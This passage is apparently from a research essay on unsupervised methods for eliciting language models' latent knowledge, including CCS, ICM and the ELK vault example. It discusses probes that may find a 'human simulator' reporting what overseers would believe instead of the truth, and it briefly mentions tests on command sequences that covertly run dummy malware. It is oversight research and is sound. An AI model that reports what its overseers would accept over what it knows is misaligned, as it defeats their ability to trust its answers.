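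This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the test only has to identify a feature, and researchers can choose questions on which it works. If one feature indicates uncertainty about problems that people know they can't solve, researchers can discard it and use the other to check the vault. This requires each feature to represent the same thing on both kinds of question.

A harder case is a feature that combines the two. Someone might know everything the model knows but share a few widespread misconceptions. He would be confident, and usually right, about problems that nobody else can solve, so he would pass the test. He would still be wrong wherever the misconceptions apply. An overconfident pundit with no special knowledge would pass too. Confidence is even weaker evidence if the methods are overconfident about questions that have no answer, as Canavan and colleagues found.

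The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that doesn't depend on anyone feeling unsure. It compares a reporter's answers in two situations with identical camera footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so a reporter that gives different answers isn't the human simulator. But the two situations may also differ in irrelevant ways, and the reporter could be responding to one of those differences.

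### How many truth-like features could there be?

A commenter on the essay, probably Fabien Roger, raised a more mathematical objection to the first hypothesis. The commenter considers even a few thousand truth-like features an optimistic estimate and gives an example with far more.

Suppose a model stores each of d facts in its own position in the activations. The first fact is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and the negation of a fact has −1 in place of 1. Now take a probe whose weights θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_d are each either 1 or −1. For fact number i,

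θ · φ(fact i) = θ_i

θ · φ(negation of fact i) = −θ_i

The probe always gives a fact and its negation opposite values. If b is zero and σ turns these values into probabilities, they add up to exactly 1, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number brings the probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as one likes, so every choice of weights can be given a CCS loss close to zero. With three facts there are eight such probes, and the one with weights (1, 1, −1) accepts the first two facts and rejects the third. With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

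Here a linear probe can express every rival answer, which the theorems about the CCS loss did not show. In that sense, the rivals are as simple as the truth.

The commenter doesn't think real models store facts like this. He expects them to have directions for groups of facts, such as the claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, or the claims that go with climate change being real. A few hundred groups would be enough to cause the same explosion in the number of combinations. A model that learned to use truth might combine these groups in the right way instead of developing a separate truth feature, and truth would then be just one of an enormous number of combinations.

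The 2022 probe trained only on Amazon reviews did about as well across the datasets as probes trained on each one. If every group of questions had an independent direction, that probe would have been useless on other kinds of questions, because knowing the right sign for one group would not help determine it for another. Present models must therefore share some structure between tasks, although they could still store particular controversies separately.

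Three hundred known answers, one from each group, would also be enough to determine 300 signs. The problem is groups that contain only superhuman questions or questions on which everyone makes the same mistake.

In *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, Huben (2022) describes asking Burns by email about rival features. Burns replied that, empirically, the method seemed to work rather than find stranger features. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it became less convincing after DeepMind's experiments produced probes that followed the stated opinion of a character named Alice.

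### Beliefs that pass every consistency check

One response is to add more rules, for example that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone, or that B is at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. But simulated beliefs would probably satisfy these rules too, as *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* predicts. Someone who wrongly believes that the diamond is in the vault will also believe that the vault isn't empty and that nobody has stolen the diamond. These beliefs are as consistent with one another as the true ones.

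Real people break the rules of probability, so a strict enough search might exclude a faithful simulation of an average person, but it would not exclude a simulation of a careful reasoner with false premises. The search might even exclude the model's own knowledge, since calculating exact probabilities for many related claims takes an enormous amount of computation. For this reason, the DeepMind researchers doubt that even a very capable system would have fully consistent beliefs.

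They also point out that the simulated reasoner doesn't have to be human. When a model processes a claim, it may be useful for it to simulate a reasoner just like itself that is wrong about that claim. Such a reasoner would be confident about superhuman questions, so Barnes's test would not detect it. If the model is used only to make predictions, it may not matter whose beliefs a probe has found, as long as they are right. But simulated reasoners can disagree about important predictions, and then it does matter.

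This argument remains speculative. The DeepMind researchers tried to show that CCS can pick up mistaken beliefs that go with a political position, without naming anyone who held them. Their probes were inaccurate and inconsistent, possibly because the hypothesis is wrong, Chinchilla was too weak or their code had a bug. Most of the researchers still thought the hypothesis was at least 90 percent likely to be right.

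### Rejecting anything a coherent view calls bad

The comment with the counting argument also suggests a way to live with many truth-like features. Instead of identifying the model's own view, a developer could ask whether any coherent view considers a plan bad. For a plan x, the score is

B(x) = the highest consistency of any predictor f for which f(x) ≠ f(obviously good plans)

To calculate it, an algorithm searches for a predictor that puts x in a different class from plans that are clearly fine. If it can find one only by breaking the rules of consistency, the score is low and the plan passes. If a consistent predictor separates x from the good plans, the score is high and the developer rejects it. With only the two reporters from the vault as candidates, the results would be:

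| What happens | Human simulator | Direct translator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and looks safe | Good | Good | Accept |
| Diamond stolen but looks safe | Good | Bad | Reject |
| Diamond safe but looks stolen | Bad | Good | Reject |
| Diamond stolen and looks stolen | Bad | Bad | Reject |

The developer doesn't need to find out which reporter is honest. The third row is a false alarm, which may be acceptable in a vault. A system could then choose plans by how good their outcomes look, minus a large penalty proportional to B(x).

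This repair runs into the problem it was meant to avoid. In the example with one position per fact, changing a single weight makes a probe reject any new fact without affecting the others. So for every new plan, there is a perfectly consistent probe that rejects it, and the developer would have to reject them all. The commenter recognises that the method needs some preference for simple or salient features, to exclude views of no interest without excluding the truth, but finding a preference that reliably does this is much of the original problem.

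Even if the method worked, it would be useful mainly for vetoing dangerous plans. If coherent views on a scientific question conflicted, it would not show which was right.

### Errors that people share

A language model learns from millions of people, who make different mistakes. These mistakes might cancel out, in which case even a model that only reproduces what people believe would be more accurate than any one of them.

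The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. Take questions with two possible answers, and five sources that are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

so a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. With more and more sources, its accuracy approaches 100 percent.

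Now suppose all the sources share one misconception that makes them wrong on 20 percent of the questions. To keep their individual accuracy at 70 percent, they must be right on 87.5 percent of the others, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. If their remaining errors are independent, the accuracy of the majority is as follows:

| Number of sources | All errors independent | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
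| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

The last column cannot rise above 80 percent, however many sources are added. Each source is as accurate as before, so measuring its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

More sophisticated ways of combining sources have the same weakness. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each source is when nobody knows the right answers. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each source's error rates. It then updates the answers, giving more weight to the sources that seem reliable, and repeats the process. The basic version assumes that, given the right answer, sources make their errors independently.

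Adding a sixth source that is always right shows why that assumption matters. It agrees with each of the other five on 70 percent of the questions. If all errors are independent, any two of those five agree on only 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²), so the accurate source agrees most with the rest. With the shared misconception, any two of the five agree on 82.5 percent, because they always agree when the misconception applies. The accurate source now agrees least with the others, so a method that judges sources by agreement will probably rate it least reliable.

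ICM rewards labels that the model can predict from one another, and a widespread misconception can make false labels easy to predict. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple alternatives to ICM to elicit superhuman knowledge, because these alternatives may fail where human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong. CCS faces a similar risk if a shared belief stands out more in the activations than the truth does.

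A language model could still do better than this example suggests. Besides opinions, its training text includes measurements and reports of outcomes, from which it might learn that the popular answer is wrong. It might also learn that the few people who reject a misconception are more reliable on related questions. A majority vote uses neither kind of evidence. Even if the model learns the correct answer, it must also represent the popular one to predict what most people write, so the unsupervised search could still find the popular one instead.

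## Can a model know what no person has written?

An unsupervised method can do better than human evaluators only if the model has information that they lack. For a model trained on human text, this depends on three claims:

1. Human text contains information that its authors didn't notice.
2. A model combines this information into conclusions that nobody has stated.
3. The model represents these conclusions as the truth of sentences, where a method could find them.

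The evidence is good for hidden information, more limited for new conclusions and mostly indirect for truth. The blog posts are a simple example of hidden information. The bloggers presumably didn't mean to reveal their gender through their style, but the models that Wen and colleagues tested could guess it much better than people could.

### Outplaying the players

Chess offers a cleaner test, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to imitate players of limited strength on Lichess, a free chess site. The models saw only lists of moves and the results of the games, not the rules, a board or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500.

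The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. A model of this kind gives every possible move a probability, q, and normally picks one at random in proportion. Developers can change this with a setting called the sampling temperature, τ, which usually replaces each probability with

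q^(1/τ) / (sum of q^(1/τ) over all moves)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. At temperatures near 0, the model almost always plays its most probable move. At these low temperatures, the models outplayed the people they had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a perfect imitator can't beat the best member of a group at a temperature of 1. It plays like a randomly chosen member each time, so its expected score is the group's average. At a low temperature it can do better. Suppose three people each know one subject perfectly and guess among ten possible answers on the other two. On a question from the first person's subject, the imitator's probabilities are

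right answer: (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4

each wrong answer: (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.07

Each person is right 40 percent of the time over all three subjects. An imitator that always gives its most probable answer is right every time. No one in the group could do this, although for each question one of them knew the answer. But if the two who don't know the answer share a misconception instead of guessing, the wrong answer has a probability of two thirds and the imitator gives it every time.

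This may explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes such mistakes. In common positions, moves varied less among stronger players, which left fewer individual mistakes to average out.

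The low temperature helped mainly in certain positions. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the weakest-trained model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. This fits the idea that the model avoided occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues say their results show that a model can remove errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not. A rating of 1500 is also far below a strong human player's. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do better than every author of its training data, but not that it can do better than people in general. ICM may already benefit from this kind of error removal, because it gives each claim whichever label the model assigns a higher probability.

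### Putting scattered clues together

A model could also combine clues from different documents into a fact that none of them states. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris.

One exact distance narrows a place down to a circle on the map. A second usually leaves two points, and a third shows which is right. The researchers made this harder by adding random errors to the distances and using only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They hid five cities, with about 5,000 statements on each. When asked to name each city, the model was right 56 percent of the time. It could also use the answer to infer other facts. When asked which food people commonly eat there, it gave the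 right choice an average probability of 57 percent, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

The other experiments hid different kinds of facts. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

| Hidden fact | What the training documents contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | Results of individual flips | Probabilities pointed to the right one of two biases in 22 of 24 models |
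| A function, such as x + 14 | One input and its output | Defined most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Several variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of a few variables was odd or even | Gave the right value an average probability of 80 percent |
| Two functions, neither of them named | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Better than the baseline, but poor |

The coins show how much evidence a model can combine. Someone who wants to be 90 percent sure whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time needs at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave "80 percent" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 percent coin did.

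The models seem to have worked out the hidden facts during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and didn't let it reason in writing, it essentially failed on the cities, coins and variables.

These results depend heavily on the training data. The researchers planted the hidden facts and trained the models on documents that all bore on them, whereas most of what a model reads in ordinary training is irrelevant to any particular conclusion. People also already knew the hidden facts and had words for them. GPT-3.5 had learned from human writing where Paris is, so it only needed to match an unfamiliar name to a familiar place. A scientific discovery might require a concept that nobody has described.

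Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so more recent models may well do better still. The researchers caution that they didn't know how the two models differed in design and training.

A model may also learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained models on claims from reliable and unreliable sources, along with facts that confirmed the reliable sources' claims. The models learned more from the reliable sources. This supports the idea that a model could reject a popular misconception, provided its training data contain evidence of which sources are reliable.

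### Answers that a computer can check

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 no longer learn from human text alone. Developers also have them attempt tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and writing programs that must pass tests. The training algorithm then makes successful attempts more likely.

This can turn a rare success into a reliable skill. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 50 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

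1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

When a model's attempts at a problem can be checked, training can reinforce the ones that succeed. The model then solves similar problems more often and can move on to harder ones. The result of a check may be something no person has ever written down, so a model trained this way is not limited to recombining what the writers of its training text knew.

It is less clear how much of the resulting ability is new. Wen and colleagues cite work in which base models did just as well when given enough attempts, which suggests that some of this training only makes existing abilities more reliable. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are a more striking sign that models can reach conclusions nobody had stated, at least where the proofs hold up. But they don't show how much of that ability comes from checked answers and how much from human text.

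Training with checked answers also favours representing correctness beyond the human level. Training on human text may not, and the calculation by Ravfogel and colleagues, described earlier, shows why. In their example, a model gains from tracking truth because some texts are reliably correct and others are random. On a superhuman question, no human author is reliably correct, so ρ is zero and the gain, H(0), is also zero. In a long proof, by contrast, a model benefits from recognising a mistaken step even if no person would notice it, because the mistake may cause the whole attempt to fail.

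However, the model has reason to track whether an attempt will pass the check. For a formal proof, passing the check is close to being correct. Passing only two simple tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct, as the experiment with misleading programs showed. For questions without any check, such as which research programme will succeed, the model would have to rely on what it learned elsewhere, which may not help.

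### From knowledge to sentences

A model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences. Burns gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and other games by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, so it must in some sense have superhuman concepts. But it has no language to express them in, so a probe for true sentences could not detect them.

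The chess models are an intermediate case. When Zhang and colleagues mapped one model's activations, the layout reflected which side had the advantage. The model had learned something about who was winning, but it could only write chess moves, so it never had to judge whether the sentence "White is winning" was true.

Language models that learn from checked answers are a less extreme case than MuZero, since they usually write out their reasoning in words. But training rewards the answer, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what the model computed to reach it. Training on checked answers may therefore give models more superhuman knowledge while making that knowledge harder to find with a probe for true sentences.

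Burns argues that a superhuman language model will represent whether sentences are true, or that developers can easily change it so that it does. He considers a prompt that contains very difficult questions with their correct answers, which the model has the information to give but people don't. He claims that the model will then answer similar questions correctly, because a good predictor will continue a series of correct answers with more correct ones. If so, he claims, the model must represent whether an answer is true, because this helps it predict what the speaker will say next.

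One can picture the first claim as a guess about who is speaking. Suppose the model initially considers a superhuman speaker 10,000 times less likely than an ordinary expert. On each difficult yes-or-no question, the superhuman speaker is right 95 percent of the time and the expert 50 percent. Every correct answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the superhuman speaker by

0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9

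After 15 correct answers, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.9¹⁵, or about 15,000, so the superhuman speaker is now the more likely one. But if the model has learned nothing that would let it predict such a speaker, the initial odds are effectively zero and no number of examples will help.

The blog posts give this claim only weak support, because the base model guessed the author's gender almost as well without correct answers in its prompt as with them. The result also concerns what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that a simple probe could have found the answer in the model's activations.

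Developers usually could not write the prompt that Burns describes, because nobody has the correct answers to most superhuman questions. But the prompt is a thought experiment about what the model can represent, so his argument doesn't require anyone to write it. As a practical alternative, he suggests a prompt that leads the model to assign some probability to a truthful superhuman speaker having written the text. He also thinks it is much easier to get a model to represent whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer, and a probe needs only the representation.

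### "Report the truth" or "minimise the loss"

A commenter on Burns's essay accepted the first claim and, on a suitable reading of "represent", the second. This was probably Paul Christiano, since Burns's reply mentions the commenter's thinking on eliciting latent knowledge. The commenter objected that the claims leave out how simply a probe could decode the representation. A model trained to predict text uses its knowledge to give whatever answer minimises its loss, so the important question is whether the truth is simpler to decode than that answer.

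Suppose a model can predict the result of an election better than any analyst. To predict an analyst's article, it has to estimate what the analyst will write. It might use its knowledge of polls, turnout and past elections in many separate parts of this calculation without ever computing a single value for whether a particular candidate will win. A probe would then have to compute the forecast from that scattered information.

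Burns answered that future models will probably represent truth much as present ones represent sentiment, and asked the commenter to name a relevant difference. One possible difference is that writers know how they feel about a film, and their feelings influence every sentence of the review. Writers don't know whether a superhuman claim is true, so its truth can influence a text only through its effects, as when a later article reports who won the election.

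The two held fairly similar views. Burns gave his hypothesis about a 75 to 80 percent chance of being true, mostly because developers might be able to make it true by changing the prompt or the training. The commenter thought it was probably true for models up to human level and for some time beyond. He was most concerned that models might not connect their knowledge to language, especially once they no longer learn mainly from what people write. That concern has become more pressing since 2022, as training on checked answers has become common.

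Forecasts raise a further difficulty for CCS in particular. A model's best knowledge of an election may be that a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A probe that matched this estimate would give the two halves of the contrast pair probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These are consistent, but the confidence loss would be 0.3² = 0.09, whereas a probe that gave probabilities of 1 and 0 would have no loss. CCS therefore favours false certainty in cases like this, where a model might know more than people without knowing the answer.

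### Unfamiliar sentences

Experiments on current models give some reason to doubt that a superhuman model's representation of truth, if it has one, would remain accurate on statements unlike anything in its training data.

One problem is that probes that work on plain statements can fail on the same statements with a "not" added. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), where they tested CCS and a type of probe that, unlike CCS, learns from labels. People who understand a statement can normally judge its negation too, so a probe that represented the model's beliefs should have handled the negated statements easily.

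According to the review, some results suggest that CCS may have been detecting which half of a contrast pair contained the positive answer. The subtraction step is supposed to remove this information but doesn't always succeed. A probe that detected only this would be right only as often as "Yes" is the correct answer.

The failure on negated statements could also come from the probes. The two-dimensional structure that Bürger and colleagues found suggests that a model may represent negations correctly even when a simple probe misses them.

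Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made superficial changes to how statements were presented and measured how well probes could still separate the true ones from the false ones. The separation got worse with every probing method they used, and across families of models and datasets, which makes the problem harder to blame on one type of probe. The separation was no more robust on material where the model usually answered correctly in a standard test. The researchers conclude that models rely on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether it is true.

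This is evidence against the idea that a model has a single, general representation of truth. A probe may work on well-known facts in familiar wording partly because the model has seen many similar sentences. No one has written down the answers to superhuman questions, so the model would lack that familiarity with them.

The comparison is inexact because Haller and colleagues kept the meaning of each statement and made its presentation less familiar, whereas a superhuman claim can have ordinary wording and an unfamiliar meaning. For example, "This drug will slow the disease" looks like thousands of other sentences, even if nobody knows whether it is true. A model might represent such a claim well, or it might respond to the familiar wording and represent only how plausible the claim sounds. The experiment can't show which happens, but the second possibility is a serious risk because plausibility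 also misleads human raters.

The review's guess is that language models have no real truth direction, though simple probes might still work in typical cases. It treats this as a question of degree that only experiments can settle.

### What would count as a belief

So far the argument has assumed that there is something inside a model worth calling what it "knows." Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

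- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logical relations, such as those between a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

CCS tests for only part of coherence, and researchers have measured its accuracy with ground-truth labels. But a probe could be both coherent and accurate while reading information that the model computes and then ignores. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change as expected. This test requires no labels, so it could also be run on questions that humans can't answer.

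Uniformity seems to be the hardest condition for current models to meet. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions vary with the task, the layer and the prompt. These directions also weaken when the presentation changes. Models may therefore have many local ways of separating true from false rather than anything as general as a belief.

A representation that met all four conditions might still not be the one developers want. The human simulator described earlier could be coherent, uniform and accurate on every question people can answer, and the model would certainly use it to predict what people write. Researchers could expose it only by checking its accuracy on superhuman questions, which they normally can't do.

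Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a model's own beliefs, because a language model only plays characters. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this view in 2023 with a guessing game in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. The model never settled on an object, even though the character it was playing said it had.

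On this view, a model's prediction is a mixture of what different characters would say:

p(next words) = Σ p(character) × p(next words | character)

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. A probe that finds "truth" may then have found only the opinion of whichever character the prompt makes most likely. This would explain why introducing a careful professor improved the results of several methods.

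But a model needs knowledge that isn't specific to any one character to play characters well. A model that writes both an honest chemist and a lying one needs the right answer for each, since a skilful liar has to know what to avoid saying. This is compatible with Burns's argument. He suggests that the model infers which personas could have written a text and simulates the likely ones. His argument requires only that one of them be truthful and better informed than any person.

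Human writing contains examples of honest experts and skilful liars, but none of a character who reliably knew things that no human knew. A model can learn what such a character would say only from other evidence, such as later reports of how things turned out, patterns that no author noticed and answers that passed a check.

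## Where does human judgement still enter?

A developer who uses no labels still has to decide what to ask the model, how to ask it and how to run the search. Many of these decisions don't require knowing the answers. For example, a person who can't tell which of two forecasts is better can still say that they can't each be better than the other. The limits of human evaluation return when a decision requires knowing which answers are right.

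### Setting up the search

To use CCS, a researcher has to find questions with two mutually exclusive answers and write them out as prompts. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings for each dataset and usually averaged the results, so they didn't need to know which wording was best. When they tested how few contrast pairs CCS needs, however, they trained on the wording that made the model's own answers most accurate, which they could identify only with labels.

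In ICM, the prompt's wording also specifies which concept the model should look for, such as helpfulness. If the prompt doesn't convey the concept, as in the task with poems about the sun, the search can't find the right labels.

The developer also decides which contradictions to rule out. Without the rule that two responses can't each be better than the other, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label. Anyone can write this rule without reading the responses. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for TruthfulQA depended on known answers, because the experiments took it from the golden labels.

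Researchers can choose many numerical settings without labels. In ICM, a large weight on mutual predictability usually gives better labels but can also make the algorithm reject too many new ones. Wen and colleagues therefore started with a weight of 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, depending on the speed of the search. For CCS, Burns and colleagues always trained for 1,000 passes through the data, at a learning rate that reliably gave a low loss.

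They also used the last layer of each network by default. Middle layers were more accurate for T5 and UnifiedQA, but discovering this required labels.

Finally, they used labels to select examples so that both answers were right equally often. A researcher without labels could approximate this by tossing a coin for each question and asking the negated version if it lands tails. "Yes" would then be right about half the time, whatever the true answers are. This works only if the model and the probe can handle negation. For comparisons, randomly swapping the two options is enough.

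An unbalanced training set isn't always harmful. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA probes only on wrong solutions to maths problems, the probes did about as well as those trained on balanced data, or better. This surprised the researchers, because the subtraction step should have removed the information about truth. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as the researchers had expected.

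### Which end of the probe means "true"?

CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the test labels and reported the higher accuracy. This procedure never gives a result below 50 percent, so it slightly overstates the accuracy of a useless probe. On 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52 percent on average.

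The alternative without labels, described earlier, would in principle use "and" and "or" to work out which of the probe's two groups contains the false statements. Suppose the probe puts "The Nile is in Africa" in group A and "The Danube is in Africa" in group B. If the probe is right that the two statements differ in truth, then joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. If the probe then puts the "and" sentence in group B and the "or" sentence in group A, the researcher can conclude that B is the false group without knowing where either river is.

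A single pair of statements is weak evidence, because the probe makes mistakes. Suppose half of all statements are true and the probe is right 71 percent of the time, about the average for CCS in 2022, with independent errors. If an "and" sentence joins one statement from each group, the probability that it is really false is

1 − (0.71 × 0.29) ≈ 0.79

and the probability that the probe puts it in the false group is

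(0.79 × 0.71) + (0.21 × 0.29) ≈ 0.62

A majority vote over a few hundred such sentences would then almost certainly be right. But this assumes that the probe is as accurate on combined sentences as on simple ones. The researcher should also use "and" and "or" sentences in equal numbers. Most of the "and" sentences are false, so subtracting their average activations could remove the information about truth.

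A simpler way to choose the probe's direction would be to test it on a few questions with known answers. If the probe is right 71 percent of the time, a majority over 25 such questions picks the correct direction about 99 percent of the time. The questions can be easy enough for humans to answer, as long as the same end of the probe also means "true" on questions that humans can't answer.

### Which choices need known answers?

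Most of these choices can be made with or without known answers:

| Choice | Without known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of "Yes" and "No" | Negate or reorder questions at random | Select equal numbers of each |
| Wording | Average over several prompts | Keep the most accurate prompt |
| Contradictions | State which claims exclude each other | Group claims by their golden labels |
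| Layer | Fix it in advance or choose the lowest loss | Choose the most accurate layer |
| Other settings | Watch the loss or the speed of the search | Watch the accuracy |
| When to stop | Fix the number of steps | Stop when accuracy peaks |
| Which end means "true" | Test "and" and "or" sentences | Keep the direction that scores better |

A developer whose questions are too hard for humans to answer can use only the options in the middle column, so results that relied on the right-hand column may be too optimistic. The middle-column options are always available, but they may work badly. In the failed reproductions of ICM, for example, a fixed number of steps would have worked badly if it had ended the search long after accuracy peaked.

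The developer could instead tune the method on questions with known answers and keep the same settings for the other questions, as Canavan and colleagues did when they chose a layer. This again relies on easy-to-hard generalization, but only for a few settings.

### Writing principles and checking how a model reads them

When the labels depend on values, people have to do more than set up the search. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles a model should follow. ICM would label which of two responses better follows a principle, and developers would use these labels to train a reward model, which they would then use to train an assistant. People would still write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

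People can write a principle such as "be honest" without knowing whether any particular answer is true, but checking how the model interprets it is harder. Developers can read the model's labels for cases they understand, but the model might apply "harmless" as intended in those cases and differently where the harm is too subtle for people to notice. Wen and colleagues propose checking the interpretation with scalable oversight, which means giving people help, often from other AI models, in evaluating difficult work. The reliability of the check is therefore limited by the quality of that help.

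People also need to decide which questions have a right answer at all. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted a method to give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

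relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The result is 50 percent if a method treats both kinds alike, and approaches 100 percent if the political claims all score close to the average maths solution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 percent, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

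A probe trained on labels did much better when the researchers labelled the political claims 0.5. People could supply such labels even for superhuman questions, because they can often recognise a claim about values without knowing whether anyone could settle it.

### Moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether ICM could replace human labels on moral questions. Its labels mostly matched the crowd's verdicts on everyday moral judgements. Three of the four models also did slightly better on these judgements after fine-tuning on ICM's labels than on human ones. According to the paper, the models trained on human labels started from chat versions, so the labels may not be the only difference between the two groups.

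On a second benchmark, ETHICS, fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks. The largest gains were on common-sense morality, where accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent for the smaller Llama model and from 67 to 96 percent for Mistral-7B.

The reference answers are human opinions, so these results don't show that ICM's judgements are better than people's. The everyday judgements come from a collection that its creators describe as a record of what participants thought, not of what is right. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded ambiguous cases. High accuracy therefore means agreeing with a particular group of people, mostly on cases where they agree with one another.

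The researchers also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 rights with 213 groups of people. On average, base models failed on 11.97 percent of the statements, chat models on 9.85 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that ICM brings out a capacity for fairer judgement that the models already had.

Some of the improvement could instead come from a tendency to give every claim the same label, which ICM's mutual predictability score favours. The test measures how consistently a model affirms each right for each group, so answering "True" every time would presumably give a perfect score. Adding rights that nobody should have, or false statements about who has which rights, would help distinguish this tendency from a better understanding of equality.

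All the models also failed less often when a statement said a group "should have" a right than when it said the group "has" it. Alizadeh and colleagues think models have learned human aspirations against bias. But a model that treats "has" as a claim about current law might reject a statement because some country denies that right, which would be accurate rather than biased.

Whether unsupervised elicitation could go beyond human moral judgement depends partly on what morality is. If there are moral facts that people can get wrong, human labels have the same weakness here as in mathematics. If morality depends on what people would endorse after careful thought, a method that ignored human judgement would leave out what morality depends on. Alizadeh and colleagues don't try to settle this, but they say human oversight remains essential for verifying a model after training and for judging cases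 in context.

### Would a few reliable labels do better?

Since people have to make so many choices anyway, they might do better to label the questions they can answer. Some results with ICM suggest this. Wen and colleagues trained one assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with ICM's labels and another with Anthropic's human labels. Their average scores were about equal, but the assistant trained with human labels did better on maths and coding, while the other did better on chat and safety. The researchers suspect that human labels are higher quality for tasks with clear-cut answers.

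For superhuman questions, researchers would have to train a probe on labels from easier questions, and those labels don't fully determine what the probe learns. If a probe has thousands of weights and a researcher has a hundred labels, many different probes will fit every label but disagree about new questions. Training will find a probe that works on harder questions only if truth is among the easiest features to find that fit the labels. If the model doesn't represent truth in a simple form, a simple probe can't read it, no matter how many labels the researcher collects. A more complicated probe could fit the labels, but it might learn to predict what people would say.

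Like methods that use labels, CCS requires truth to have a simple representation in the model, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so this requirement is not a reason to leave labels out. Other reasons could still justify leaving them out, such as errors in the labels or the risk that they favour what humans believe over what is true.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase, who later worked on ICM, and colleagues were optimistic about this kind of training. Canavan and colleagues accept that easy-to-hard methods have performed well on a variety of datasets, but they tested whether this would continue under less favourable conditions. They trained a probe on the labelled number comparisons described earlier and applied it to much harder tasks.

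The best result came from a test with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences were safe, and others downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to do an ordinary task. A method's score is how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on numbers scored 0.87. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, as would be likely in practice, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75.

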